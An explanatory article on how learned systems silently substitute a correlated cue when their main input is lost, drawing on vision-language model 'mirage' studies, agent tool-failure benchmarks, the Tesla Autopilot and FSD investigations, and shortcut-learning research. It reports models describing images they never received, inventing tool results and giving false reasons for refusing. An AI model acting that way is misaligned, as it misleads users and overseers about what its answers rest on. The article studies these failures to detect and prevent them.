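# How learned systems silently switch to a correlated cue when their main input fails

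## What does it mean to lose a signal and carry on without saying so?

Silent substitution occurs when an automated system loses the input its answer should rest on and switches to another cue that usually agrees with that input, without alerting the user. It occurs in driver-assistance systems, speech recognisers, medical image readers and software agents. Engineers described similar behaviour in autopilots and process plants in the 1980s, long before learned systems did such work.

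Suppose a user photographs a mole, attaches the photo to a message and asks for a diagnosis. The upload fails and only the text arrives, but the reply describes the mole and diagnoses melanoma. In *Mirage*, Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026) deliberately reproduced this situation. They told Gemini-3-Pro, then one of Google's leading models, that one file was attached and asked for a description and final diagnosis of "my skin mole", but sent no image. They made this request 200 times, and did the same for four other kinds of medical image. Many replies gave no diagnosis, some because they pointed out the missing image, and many others gave the diagnosis as "normal". Replies that diagnosed a disease outnumbered each of these groups, and melanoma was among the most frequent diagnoses.

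Gemini-3-Pro is a vision-language model, which takes images and text as input and produces text. The photograph is the primary signal here, the input a correct answer should be based on. A substitute cue is another input, or a learned expectation, that usually agrees with the primary signal and takes its place. In the mole case, the substitute cue is presumably the wording of the message and what the model learned in training about the pictures that accompany such questions.

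A signal can be lost even when a file arrives, because the file may be corrupted, out of date, or someone else's. In *Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline*, Ahmed, Miah and colleagues (2026) describe the wrong image as a particularly dangerous case, because models respond to a misrouted scan or a stale screenshot much as they would to a real image of the expected kind.

Systems that don't work with images can lose their primary signal too. An agent is a language model that works through a task by calling tools such as databases and web services, and its primary signal is often a tool's result. The harness, the ordinary program code around the agent, runs those calls and returns the results, so a fault in the harness can also make the agent lose its signal. A reward model learns from human preferences to score answers, and developers use its scores to train another model. It needs the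 question to judge the answer, but it can produce a score even when the question is missing.

### Four outcomes

After a loss, a system can do one of four things:

1. Report the loss and stop. This is abstention: declining to answer or act because the needed input is missing or inadequate.
2. Continue on the substitute cue and warn the user.
3. Continue silently and be right.
4. Continue silently and be wrong.

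Asadi and colleagues expect a model without its image to refuse and ask for the missing data. That works for a photograph of a mole, which takes a few seconds to attach again, but not for an aircraft. In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), a paper on the people who supervise automatic plants and cockpits, Bainbridge pointed out that some processes must be stabilised because nobody can simply shut them down. For those, continuing with a warning is usually the best outcome on the list.

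Sethi, Kenzhebayev and colleagues (2026) use similar categories to grade agents in *Fabrication After Tool Failure*. They gave models tools that returned unusable data and sorted the replies under four labels. In their illustration, a user asks for an account balance and the tool returns "#Zx!!". In an honest report, the model withholds the balance and says the value was unreadable. In a hedged answer, it passes the string on with a warning that it may be corrupt. In a fabrication, it states as fact a balance it never received, either an invented $4,182.30 or the garbled string itself. The fourth label, unfaithful refusal, is not in the list above. The model withholds the balance but gives a false reason, saying it cannot access account balances when the tool exists to do that.

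In their benchmark, a silent answer also has almost no chance of being right, because all the accounts and values are fictional and only the tool holds them. The answers to real questions are often much easier to guess.

### How right answers hide wrong ones

If a system loses its main input but still gets the right answer from a correlated cue, a user who sees only the output cannot tell that the input failed. Because the answer is correct, the user has little reason to check.

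The usual vocabulary of computer reliability has the same blind spot. In 2004 Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues, in *Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing*, defined a failure as an event in which the delivered service deviates from correct service. An error is a state inside the system that may lead to a failure, and it stays latent until something detects it. By these definitions a system that has lost its photograph and guessed correctly has not failed at all. It has a latent error, which no count of failures will include. The failure comes when a guess goes wrong, and by then the system may have a long record of good answers. (Their term "silent failure" means something else, a system that delivers no output whatever. A confident wrong diagnosis is, in their terms, an unsignalled failure of content.)

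In *Rules of Machine Learning*, a guide for engineers, Zinkevich considers this problem more common in machine learning than in other software. If a table of input data stops updating, the learned system adjusts, and its behaviour stays "reasonably good" while gradually getting worse. Google Play once used a table that was six months out of date, and refreshing it alone raised the install rate by 2%.

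In 1985, the outer right engine of a China Airlines 747 slowly lost power, and the autopilot corrected for the pull to one side until it could correct no further (Norman, 1989, *The "Problem" of Automation*). The crew then had no time to find the cause, and the aircraft rolled and dived 31,500 feet before they recovered it. The autopilot had lost thrust rather than an input, so this was not silent substitution, but it was similar because the long period of successful compensation hid the problem and left the crew unprepared when compensation failed. Bainbridge had already warned that automatic control can "camouflage" a failure in this way, and concluded that "automatic systems should fail obviously".

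A small calculation shows how little of this reaches an average. Suppose a system sorts photographs of moles into harmless and suspicious. With the photograph it is right 98% of the time, and in 2% of cases the photograph never arrives. Write *a* for accuracy with the primary signal, *s* for the accuracy of the substitute cue, and *p* for the share of cases in which the signal is missing. Overall accuracy is then (1 − *p*) × *a* + *p* × *s*. For 10,000 cases:

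| What happens without the photograph | Right, of 9,800 with a photograph | Right, of 200 without | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Substitute is right 90% of the time | 9,604 | 180 | 97.84% |
| Substitute is right 50% of the time | 9,604 | 100 | 97.04% |
| System declines to answer | 9,604 | 0 | 96.04% |

A developer might get the 90% in the first row by testing the substitute on ordinary cases, but cases with a lost signal may not be ordinary. Perhaps uploads fail mostly for large close-up photographs, and people take close-ups of the moles that worry them. "Probably harmless" is then a poor guess for the cases that depend on it, and its accuracy might drop to 50%. Overall accuracy would then be 97.04%, less than a point below the 98% of a system that never loses a photograph, even though half the users whose photographs were lost would get a wrong answer.

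The shortfall from 98% equals *p* × (*a* − *s*). Because the loss is rare, with *p* at 2%, the shortfall could not exceed 1.96 points even if the substitute were wrong every time, however serious the harm in each case. A sample may also be too small to measure the shortfall reliably. If a developer measured the first two rows on separate samples of 1,000 cases, the difference between the results would have a standard error of about 0.7 points, nearly as large as the 0.8-point gap. The last row is lowest because a plain accuracy score counts a declined question as a miss, so the system that admits the loss scores a full point below the one that guesses and is wrong half the time.

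*Evaluation Blindness* (Bajaj, 2026) calls such a measure blind to a class of failures, meaning that it returns a value indistinguishable from a healthy one while the system is failing, and nothing else flags the discrepancy. In the example, scoring the 200 cases separately would reveal the problem, because the difference between 90% and 50% is hard to miss. But that is possible only if something recorded which uploads failed.

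Waiting for users to complain is a weak alternative. *Invisible failures in human-AI interactions* (2026), an analysis of conversations between people and AI systems, found that overt signs such as complaints and explicit corrections accompanied just 12% of failures. That figure covers failures of every sort, and lost inputs may be easier or harder to spot than most. The user who attached the photograph has a chance of noticing the failure, but as Ahmed and colleagues observe, a radiology report or an invoice field often goes to a person or program that never saw the model's input and can't detect the failure from the text alone.

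### Ordinary error, invented detail and disclosed fallback

In an ordinary error, the system receives the input but misreads it, as when a model examines a clear photograph of a harmless mole and calls it melanoma. A sharper photograph or better training on moles might prevent that mistake, but neither helps if the model receives no photograph. An ordinary error is also wrong by definition, whereas an answer produced by silent substitution may be correct, because the term describes only where the answer came from.

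People often use "hallucination" both for inventing details about an input the model has and for carrying on as if a missing input were there. Asadi and colleagues separate the two. In their usage, a model hallucinates when it fills in unsupported details within a valid frame, for example by adding an object to a picture it was given. A mirage occurs when a vision-language model describes, or reasons from, an image it was not given, without expressing doubt. Every statement in a mirage can happen to be correct, so checking for false statements may not reveal it. Silent substitution is broader than mirage or fabrication because it also includes systems that make no statements, such as a car that steers by the wrong cue.

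The boundary is less clear when part of the input survives. *When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate* (Kaynar, Yan and Kingsford, 2026) reports a run in which a file read returned only half the rows of a sales table. The agent added them up and gave $32,000 as the total revenue across all rows, but the true total was $48,750. The sum was correct for the rows it had. This still counts as a loss because the question was about the whole table, which was the primary signal.

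Disclosed fallback can use the same substitute cue as silent fallback, but the system announces the change. Engineers often build systems this way. Avižienis and colleagues describe degraded modes of service that the system signals to its users, ranging from minor reductions to emergency service and safe shutdown. Norman argues for such announcements by imagining that the captain of the 747 had handed control to the first officer instead of the autopilot. The first officer would have made the same corrections, but would probably have remarked at some point, "I seem to be correcting this thing more and more". Norman blames these incidents on the lack of feedback rather than on automation.

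Bainbridge was warier, and advised against designing computers to degrade gracefully at all, because gradual decline makes failure harder to monitor. Announcing the failure answers much of that objection, but warnings have drawbacks too. Bainbridge remarks that too many flashing red lights confuse operators, and Norman lists the overuse of alarms among the faults of modern equipment. A mechanism that monitors for lost inputs can also miss a loss or raise a false alarm. In a system that declines to answer when an input is lost, a false alarm causes false abstention, where the system declines although the input is present and usable. A model could avoid silent substitution entirely by always asking for the photograph again, but it would then be useless.

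### Detection, reporting and the replacement

Three questions about any case are easy to confuse: whether the system detected the loss, whether it reported the loss, and what it acted on instead.

A truthful report that an input is missing is good evidence that the system detected the loss, provided it doesn't issue the same report when the input is there. Silence is much weaker evidence that it detected nothing. A model might register internally that no image has arrived and still produce an answer, and a developer would repair that model differently from one that never registered the loss. The unfaithful refusals in the bank example suggest that a model can detect a problem without reporting it truthfully. The models withheld the value, so the unusable result had probably affected them, but they gave the user a false explanation.

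How much a system must detect for itself depends on the kind of failure. Sethi and colleagues call a tool failure signalled when the tool's response indicates that the call failed, as with a timeout or a server error. In an unsignalled failure, the response has a success status but its content is empty, redacted, corrupted or cut short. The model only has to report a signalled failure, but it must first detect an unsignalled one, for example by recognising that "#Zx!!" is not a valid balance.

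Different models can also replace the same lost input in different ways. *Vision-language models for chest radiography do not always need the image* (2026) tested models by removing the X-ray and asking whether particular findings were present. Gemma-4-26B declined every such question. Mistral-Small-4-119B kept 86% of its correct answers while answering "yes" to only 1.6% of the questions, so it seems to have done little more than answer "no" by default. Qwen3-VL-32B answered "yes" about 30% of the time and kept 64% of its correct answers, which suggests it used some other cue, perhaps in the wording. A single model's behavior can also vary with the type of question. In the no-image test of *OneScene-Bench* (2026), Gemma-4-31B refused 293 of 300 questions about spatial relations but only 21 of 700 counting questions.

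The model may also have relied on a default answer of "no" while it still had the X-ray. The default would then be a shortcut, a rule that works on the training data because of a correlation and fails when the correlation breaks. If so, removing the X-ray changed very little, and there was hardly a switch to report.

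## What have driver-assistance systems done when they could not read the road?

A driver-assistance system steers, brakes and accelerates a car while a human driver supervises. It relies mainly on its view of the road, and worn paint, sun glare, fog or dust can take away part of that view at full speed. Two US federal investigations document what Tesla's systems did in such conditions. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) examined a fatal 2018 crash in Mountain View, California, and largely established which cue the car followed. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), which regulates vehicle safety, is still examining nine later crashes in poor visibility. Its published findings are that the cars carried on without a timely warning, but they do not establish what guided the cars.

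### The Mountain View crash

On the morning of March 23, 2018, Walter Huang, a 38-year-old Apple engineer, was travelling south on Highway 101 in a Tesla Model X. Autopilot, Tesla's driver-assistance package, had been on for almost 19 minutes. Its cruise control managed the speed and following distance, and its lane-keeping feature, Autosteer, did the steering.

The car was in the second lane from the left. The leftmost lane was an exit to another highway. Where the two lanes separate, white lines enclose a gore area, a triangle of pavement that drivers are not supposed to enter. The triangle widens until it reaches the end of a concrete barrier. Partway along, it is about as wide as a lane and has a painted line on each side.

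CollisionWeek's *NTSB Says Tesla Crash Investigation Demonstrates Limitations* (2020) gives the NTSB's account of the last ten seconds, which comes from the car's own log. Between ten and six seconds before impact, the Model X was following another vehicle at 64 to 66 mph. The gap was about 83 feet, which at that speed is less than a second's travel. The cruise control was set to 75 mph, so the vehicle in front was holding the car back. At 5.9 seconds, about 560 feet from the barrier, Autosteer began to steer left towards the gore area. It detected no force from the driver's hands on the wheel at that moment or at any time up to the impact. (The NTSB's preliminary report had put the start of the steering about a second earlier.)

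GlobalSpec's *Tesla crash* reports the NTSB's finding that a Tesla had "lost acquisition of lane lines" and begun following lines to the left before it crashed. Worn markings where the road split may have caused this. About 3.5 seconds before impact, the system detected what the NTSB called a "right high-confidence lane line". By then the car was near the centre of the gore area, the space between the diverging lanes, and was tracking the wide white lines on both sides.

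Based on the layout of the road, the line the car followed out of its lane was probably the far edge of the gore area, which is also the right-hand edge of the exit lane. The line it then detected on its right would be the near edge of the gore area, which should have been on its left. The headline of The Washington Post's *In 2018 crash, Tesla's Autopilot just followed the lane lines* (2024) is accurate in that the car was following painted lane edges, but the space between them was not a lane.

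Moving left also took the car out from behind the vehicle it had been following. With no traffic ahead, the cruise control accelerated towards its 75 mph setting. *NTSB Report Says Tesla Was Accelerating* (The Truth About Cars, 2018) reports from the preliminary findings that the speed rose from 62 to 70.8 mph. The forward collision warning gave no alert, automatic emergency braking did not activate, and Huang neither braked nor steered. The car hit the crash attenuator, a cushioning device at the end of the barrier. An earlier crash had wrecked the attenuator, and nobody had repaired it. Huang died in hospital.

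Each feature did what would have been right on an ordinary stretch of road. The nearest clear lines on either side of a car are nearly always the edges of its lane, and speeding up is usually safe when there is no vehicle ahead. Both rules failed at the same place, and the cruise control made the result worse by accelerating toward a barrier because there was no traffic ahead.

The NTSB described a system that lost the lines it was supposed to follow, then followed others and kept steering without an alert. That sequence has both parts of a silent switch, though the case is less clear-cut than a photograph that never arrives. The cameras were working, so someone might call this an ordinary error in which the system saw the road and misread it.

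The words "high-confidence" also matter for designing a warning. A check on how confident the system was in its lane lines might have raised an alarm just after the system lost them. From 3.5 seconds onward, the same check would probably have raised no alarm, because the system was confident of a line that led to the barrier. If the system lost the lane lines at the first steering movement, the check had about 2.4 seconds to raise an alarm.

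The Nation Thailand's *Deadly Tesla crash tied to technology and human failures, NTSB says* reports that Autopilot had steered towards the same spot days before the crash and Huang had corrected it. He had told relatives that this had happened there several times. In the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety's *Fatal Tesla crash highlights risk of partial automation*, David Aylor, a professional tester, describes similar experiences in a different model, a Model S, which lost track of lane markings and began to drift, and which crossed lines without telling the driver to take over. These accounts make it unlikely that the fault was a one-off, but they don't show how often it happened per mile.

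### Full Self-Driving in glare, fog and dust

Full Self-Driving (FSD) is a later, more capable Tesla system that also drives on city streets but, despite its name, requires a supervising driver. NHTSA opened an investigation on October 17, 2024, after reports of four FSD crashes in reduced visibility. By March 2026, it had identified nine such crashes, one of them fatal. It then upgraded the case to an engineering analysis, which it must complete before it can pursue a recall. The analysis covers about 3.2 million vehicles. Just Auto's *NHTSA steps up Tesla FSD probe* reports that the agency was checking six more crashes for a possible connection.

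The investigation concerns the degradation detection system, which is meant to recognise when camera visibility is no longer good enough and warn the driver. NHTSA (2026) says the new phase will assess the system's ability to "detect degradation and alert the driver with sufficient time to respond".

Tesla introduced its degradation detection system as it moved from a combination of radar and cameras to cameras alone, a change it began in mid-2021. It sent the system to new and existing cars as a software update. Radar uses radio waves, so sun glare does not blind it and fog affects it much less than it affects a camera. Radar can therefore detect some of what a blinded camera misses. It can also help reveal when a camera is blinded, because if radar indicates an obstacle where the camera indicates open road, one of them must be wrong. Without radar, the system presumably has to judge from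 the camera images whether those same images are good enough.

Tesla's chief executive, Elon Musk, wrote that "vision has become so good that radar actually reduces signal/noise", and predicted that pure vision would be safer than vision with radar. His messages appear in Electrek's *NHTSA targets Tesla's 'Radar Saves Us' document in FSD crash probe* (2026). An extra sensor does cause problems if its false readings make the car brake needlessly. Musk also conceded that cameras plus high-resolution radar would beat cameras alone, but said that no such radar existed. Electrek's editor, a persistent critic of Tesla's decision to drop radar, disputes that, and reports that Tesla engineers had warned that rain or sun could blind the cameras.

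NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026), which closed the first phase, reports the main finding so far. In the crashes the agency reviewed, FSD did not detect common conditions that impaired its view, or did not alert the driver to the deterioration, until immediately before the crash. Tesla's responses revealed further crashes in similar surroundings, where FSD again either missed the impairment or alerted the driver too late to react. In each of these further crashes, FSD had also lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it.

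NHTSA's published summary does not separate crashes in which FSD failed to detect the poor visibility from those in which it detected the problem but warned the driver too late or not at all. The summary therefore shows that FSD did not warn drivers in time, but not whether it had detected the poor visibility in any given crash.

Nine crashes also cannot show how often the system fails to warn. A timely warning often prevents a crash, and the file includes only crashes, so it would contain few timely warnings even if the system usually gave them. The file also omits drives on which FSD lost its view, continued without warning and met nothing in the road. The count of crashes may be too low as well, since Tesla told NHTSA that limits in its data and labelling had prevented it from identifying crashes consistently.

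Tesla began developing an update to the degradation detection system on June 28, 2024, the day after it reported the fatal crash to NHTSA and seven months after the crash. Tesla estimated that the update might have affected three of the nine crashes if the cars had had it. When NHTSA closed the first phase, it did not know when Tesla had deployed the update or which cars had it. In April 2025, Tesla also announced a "direct photon-counting" capability that it said eliminates the degradation caused by glare.

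### The intervals NHTSA asked about

On July 2, 2026, the agency sent Tesla 24 further requests in NHTSA's *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026). They concern conditions that a car cannot clear for itself, as it can usually clear rain with wipers and darkness with headlights. For conditions severe enough that FSD hands control back, NHTSA wants to know:

1. how long the system takes to recognise a reduced-visibility condition after it first comes into view;
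2. how long it then takes to decide whether to stay engaged;
3. how much time passes between first detection and an alert to the driver;
4. how much time passes between the alert and disengagement;
5. what the car does at or before disengagement, such as braking or steering.

The agency also asks which conditions FSD recognises but drives through anyway, and which it cannot recognise at all.

A one-second delay in alerting the driver can cause a crash. Suppose a car travelling at 65 mph, or about 95 feet per second, enters glare that hides a stopped vehicle 600 feet ahead. If the system takes two seconds to recognise the glare and another second to sound an alert, about 314 feet remain. A driver who reacts in 1.5 seconds then has about 170 feet to brake. Hard braking from that speed takes about 200 feet on a dry road, so the car hits the stopped vehicle at roughly 25 mph. If the alert came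 one second earlier, the car would stop with more than 60 feet to spare. An alert immediately before the crash gives the driver no time to brake.

Warning drivers sooner and on weaker evidence would catch more failures but also produce more false alarms. NHTSA asks Tesla for the threshold that triggers each alert and for counts of correct detections, misses and false alarms. It also asks about every update since April 2023 that reduced false detections and unnecessary braking in poor visibility, and whether those updates had side effects. If Tesla achieved these reductions by requiring stronger evidence of a problem, the system may also have become slower to detect real problems. The public documents do not show whether that happened.

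NHTSA's most publicized request concerns an internal document titled "Radar Saves Us", which Tesla gave the agency during the first phase. NHTSA wants the tests and correspondence behind the document, which it considers particularly relevant to changes in the degradation detection system and to Tesla's understanding of the limits of using cameras alone. The document is not public, but Electrek, guessing from the title, believes it almost certainly contains evidence that radar detects things that cameras miss.

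Tesla's answers were due on August 12. On August 6, NHTSA's *Memo Granting IR Response Extension Request for EA26002-01* (2026) extended the deadline to September 23 for eight of the requests, including those about the individual crashes, the driver alerts and "Radar Saves Us". The request about the intervals was still due in August. By early December 2026, no recall, closing report or answer from Tesla appears to have become public. Transport Topics reported that Tesla did not immediately respond to Bloomberg's request for comment when the case moved up a stage in March.

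### What guided the cars in the glare

Investigators could tell which lines the car was tracking in the Mountain View crash, but the public record contains no comparable information about the crashes in glare, fog and dust.

FSD may have steered by whatever lane markings it could still detect. It may have extended the path it had planned from its last clear view, or continued its own recent motion, as researchers have found some learned driving systems do. It may also have defaulted to planning as if the road were clear wherever it detected no vehicle. That would resemble the chest X-ray model that apparently answered "no" to most questions when it had no X-ray.

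NHTSA's finding about lost or undetected vehicles fits the last possibility best. A system that plans around the objects it has detected will treat an undetected car much like an absent one, unless it has some signal that its view is poor. But the finding fits an ordinary error just as well, because the cameras were still producing some image and FSD may have misread it. "Lost track of" and "never detected" are also different situations, since a system that was tracking a car a moment ago has evidence that the car is probably still there, while one that never detected it has only what it learned about roads in general.

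The July requests might narrow this down. For each crash, NHTSA wants video, a recreation of the display the driver would have seen, and graphics of the car's planned path with other road users in it. A planned path that ran straight through a vehicle would confirm that FSD was acting as if the vehicle were absent, but it would not show why. To investigate why, engineers could use a removal test, in which they rerun the recorded drive with the camera images removed or replaced. If the planned path hardly changed, it did not depend on what the cameras could see at that moment.

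Outsiders probably can't do this. NTSB's *Investigative Outcomes and Recommendations* notes that no rule requires manufacturers to record any data about how an automated driving system was operating. Some crash reports do reach the government, but *Tesla Autopilot or FSD engaged in three more fatal crashes* (Hill and Parkinson, 2026) describes redactions in federal filings that limit what anyone can learn from them. Those three crashes are not evidence about glare or fog unless something in the files connects them to either.

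On the present record, then, the nine crashes are good evidence of silent continuation and only suggestive evidence of substitution.

### The supervising driver

Tesla maintains that the driver remains responsible. It calls the current product "FSD (Supervised)" and says in a footnote on its website that the product requires active supervision and does "not make the vehicle autonomous". The company said the Mountain View crash could have happened only if Huang "was not paying attention to the road".

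The evidence from Mountain View partly supports this. Huang had noticed the same steering fault on earlier trips and corrected it, apparently without any alert. Fox Business' *Tesla driver in fatal crash had reported problems before with 'Autopilot' feature* also reports this, based on the vehicle's data. On the day of the crash, a phone game probably distracted him. The car reached the barrier almost six seconds after it began to steer left, and a driver who was watching the road and holding the wheel could very likely have steered it back.

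The statement of probable cause in the NTSB's *Collision Between a Sport Utility Vehicle Operating With Partial Driving Automation* first cites Autopilot steering into the gore area "due to system limitations", then the driver's distraction and overreliance on the system. The board also said that the car's ineffective monitoring of driver engagement had encouraged complacency. Tesla later changed Autopilot's software to improve the vision system and warn drivers sooner when their hands were off the wheel.

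Glare and fog make supervision harder even for a conscientious driver, who cannot tell how much the camera sees. A low sun might blind the camera while a driver using a sun visor can still see the road. If the car holds its lane and speed, its behaviour does not reveal the problem. Similarly, the autopilot on the China Airlines 747 masked a failing engine by continuing to correct for it.

When the vehicle ahead slows down, FSD normally brakes by itself, so a driver who sees this happening has reason to wait for the car to respond. If FSD doesn't brake, that becomes obvious only after some of the stopping distance is gone. Without an earlier alert, the driver is still legally and physically able to intervene but doesn't know not to wait. NHTSA suggests something like this in the July letter, writing that the drivers in the nine crashes may not have known that conditions had impaired FSD's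 ability to respond to hazards, or that it was up to them to avert those hazards.

The form of an alert matters as well as its timing. In 2024 Tesla changed its "FSD Degraded" alert from red to yellow and removed the chime. A driver watching the road can hear a chime but may miss a yellow message on a screen. Softening a warning can make sense where alarms are overused. NHTSA has asked Tesla for its reasons and for any safety testing. The agency also wants Tesla to classify the alerts before each crash as visual, visual with sound, or "non-driver facing". An alert in the last category would mean that the car had detected poor visibility but had not warned the driver.

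Tesla's publicity complicates its case for driver responsibility. NHTSA lists 15 examples and asks whether each implies more capability than the system has. In one, Tesla wrote that "FSD Supervised can drive in whiteout conditions". In another, Musk wrote that FSD "can operate in all conditions", replying to a post with a video that said FSD struggles in fog, rain and direct sunlight. When a user asked about texting while FSD was driving, Musk answered, "Depending on context of surrounding traffic, yes". A driver who believed these statements would have less reason to take over when the view got worse, and would depend even more on the alert.

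Manufacturers largely decide how early that alert should come. The NTSB points out that there are no performance standards for partial automation or driver-monitoring systems.

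## Was the system relying on the substitute cue all along?

A system that still answers plausibly after losing its main input may have used that input while it was available and switched to the substitute cue only after the loss. Or it may have relied on the cue all along, in which case the loss only reveals an existing shortcut.

A switch to the substitute cue and a standing shortcut look alike from outside but need different repairs. A check for missing photographs would catch a switch but would do little about a standing shortcut, which also produces wrong answers when the photograph is present and the cue conflicts with it.

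### Removing the signal and contradicting it

A conflict test keeps both inputs but makes them disagree, unlike a removal test, which takes the primary signal away. For the mole diagnosis, a tester could pair a photograph of a melanoma with a message about "a harmless mole I've had since childhood". If the system answers "melanoma", it is using the photograph.

| How the system works | Primary signal removed | Signal and cue in conflict |
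|---|---|---|
| It followed the cue all along | Output stays the same | Output follows the cue |
| It switches when the signal vanishes | Output changes only where signal and cue disagreed | Output follows the signal |
| It weighs both | Output changes in some cases | Output follows whichever has more weight |

Removing the signal is not enough to reliably distinguish the first two rows, because the signal and the cue usually agree. If they agree in 95 of 100 ordinary cases, removing the signal changes no outputs in a system with a standing shortcut and only five in a system that switches. A tester could easily dismiss those five as noise. A conflict test uses only cases where the signal and the cue disagree, so the two systems give opposite answers in every case.

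Many real systems belong in the third row. Giving some weight to a cue can be reasonable when the signal is unclear, as in a blurred photograph, but it is a fault if the cue overrides a clear signal.

### Shortcut learning

Researchers mostly study shortcuts that a system has relied on all along under the name "shortcut learning". *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) defines a shortcut as a strategy that does well on standard benchmarks and fails only under harder conditions, such as real-world use.

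"Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks" describes a small network trained to tell stars from moons. In the training images, stars always appeared at the top right or bottom left, and moons at the top left or bottom right. The network did well on new images with the same layout. When the shapes could appear anywhere, its accuracy fell to chance, because it had learned position instead of shape.

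An ordinary test could not have exposed this. Developers usually split one dataset at random into a training set and a test set, so any correlation in the first is also in the second. Rules based on shape, position or the number of white pixels (the stars were bigger) would all have passed. Every star and moon was clearly visible, so the network learned this shortcut without any loss of signal.

The same review describes a conflict test on photographs. Standard image classifiers classify an image with the outline of a cat and the skin texture of an elephant as an elephant. Geirhos and colleagues also advise developers to test whether a baseline without the intended input does surprisingly well. Language researchers had done this two years earlier.

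### Judging a pair of sentences from one

In natural language inference, a model reads two sentences, a premise and a hypothesis, and decides whether the premise makes the hypothesis true (entailment), makes it false (contradiction) or leaves it open (neutral). The answer is supposed to depend on both sentences. The best-known dataset, SNLI, has about 570,000 pairs. To build it, researchers showed paid workers a photo caption as the premise and asked them to write one hypothesis of each kind.

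In *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data*, Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2018) trained a simple text classifier on the hypotheses alone. It chose the right label for 67.0% of the SNLI test pairs, whereas always choosing the most common label would have scored 34.3%. On MultiNLI, a dataset with more varied sources, it scored about 53%, compared with 35% for always choosing the most common label.

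The workers' writing habits made the labels predictable. They often added "nobody" or "no" to contradict a caption, and they made the caption vaguer to write something certainly true, for example by replacing "dog" with "animal". They often added a purpose, such as "to catch a stick", to write a neutral sentence. Even the word "cat" was a clue that the label was contradiction, probably because so many of the photographs showed dogs.

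*Hypothesis Only Baselines in Natural Language Inference* (Poliak, Naradowsky and colleagues, 2018) reports a similar test on ten datasets. A model that read only the hypothesis clearly beat always guessing the most common label on six of them, scoring 69.0% on SNLI. On one of the six, it also beat the best published result from models that read both sentences.

Researchers have continued to find these cues since 2018. *Hypothesis-only Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Natural Language Inference* (2024) found them in datasets written by language models, and *Product-of-Experts Training Reduces Dataset Artifacts in Natural Language Inference* (2026) lists "not", "nobody" and "never" among the words that mark a contradiction in SNLI.

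A one-sentence baseline trains a new model that never sees a premise, whereas a removal test takes the premise away from a model that learned with it. A high baseline score therefore proves that the shortcut was available, but does not prove that the full model used it.

Gururangan and colleagues tested three full models separately on the pairs their one-sentence classifier got right and the pairs it got wrong. The best model scored 93.4% on the first group and 72.7% on the second. They concluded that such models rely heavily on the cues. The drop fits that conclusion, but a model that copied the one-sentence classifier would have scored zero on the second group, so the full models must also have used the premise a good deal.

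Srikanth and Rudinger (2022) later ran a proper conflict test in *Partial-input baselines show that NLI models can ignore context, but they don't*. They took SNLI pairs that a one-sentence model or a simple word-counting model had labelled correctly, and rewrote the premise so that the right label changed. For the hypothesis "A little girl is riding her ox in a desert", the original premise had her walking an ox in a green field, a contradiction. The new premise put her on an ox in the Sahara, which made the hypothesis true. A model that relied on the hypothesis would keep its old answer.

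The full model, a version of the language model RoBERTa, mostly changed its answer to the new correct one. Across 300 rewritten pairs, it was right 76% to 90% of the time for five of the six kinds of label change. It was right only 42% of the time when the label changed from neutral to entailment. The old cue may still have influenced its answers there, or those pairs may have been harder. On ordinary SNLI pairs, the model scored 91%, and a version trained on only one sentence from each pair scored 70%. So the model usually followed the premise when it disagreed with the cue, even though the training dataset was full of shortcuts.

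However, *Measuring and Improving Attentiveness to Partial Inputs with Counterfactuals* (2023) extended that method to more tasks and found that full models may still rely on the partial cue, depending on the task and the data.

### Pneumonia and the hospital

Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018), in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, studied 158,323 chest X-rays from three American hospital systems. Pneumonia appeared in 34.2% of the scans from Mount Sinai in New York, but in only 1.2% of those from the National Institutes of Health (NIH) and 1.0% from Indiana. The source of a scan was therefore a strong clue to its likely diagnosis.

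The AUC is the chance that a model ranks a random scan with pneumonia above a random scan without it. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. A classifier trained on Mount Sinai and NIH scans together had an AUC of 0.931 on new scans from the same two places and 0.815 on scans from Indiana. Ranking every Mount Sinai scan above every NIH scan, without looking at any lungs, gave an AUC of 0.861.

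The classifier's scores within each hospital system are more informative: 0.805 on Mount Sinai scans alone and 0.733 on NIH scans alone. Telling the hospitals apart doesn't help when every scan comes from the same system, so it probably accounted for much of the 0.931.

A separate network trained to identify which hospital system an X-ray came from was right for 99.95% of NIH scans and 99.98% of Mount Sinai scans. One clue was the metal token that technicians place in the corner of the image to mark left and right, but most regions of a scan were enough to identify an NIH image. The pneumonia classifier could therefore have used this information, but these results don't show whether it did.

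To test this, Zech and colleagues varied the cue. They built training sets of 20,000 patients, half from each hospital system, with pneumonia in 5% of patients overall. When both halves had the same rate, the classifier scored 0.739 on new scans from the two systems and 0.732 on Indiana's. When nearly all the pneumonia was in the Mount Sinai half (9.9% against 0.1%), its score rose to 0.899 on scans from the two systems and fell to 0.641 on Indiana's. The rise is strong evidence that the classifier used the hospital as a cue even though the lungs were visible. The fall is less certain, since Indiana had only 39 pneumonia cases and the margins of error overlap.

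### Driving by copying the last action

Developers often build driving models by behavioural cloning, a form of imitation learning. They record what a driver saw and did, and train the model to predict the driver's action from the view. The model, or policy, then drives by carrying out its predictions.

Extra inputs can make a policy trained by imitation worse. *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) illustrates this with a dashboard light that comes on whenever the driver brakes. A policy that sees the dashboard may learn to brake when the light is on. That rule predicts the driver's braking in the recordings well, but on the road the light stays off until the policy brakes, so the policy doesn't brake when a pedestrian steps out. A policy trained with the dashboard masked has to use the pedestrian as its cue for braking.

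A car's own past actions can also serve as a substitute cue, though a less obvious one than the light. *Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories* (Wen, Lin and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a driver who waits at red and pulls away at green. A policy that repeats the previous action is wrong only when the driver moves from brake to accelerator. If the recording has 600 time steps, the policy makes one error and scores 99.8%, but on the road it would never pull away. It doesn't need a record of its past actions, because it can work out the last one by comparing the last two camera frames.

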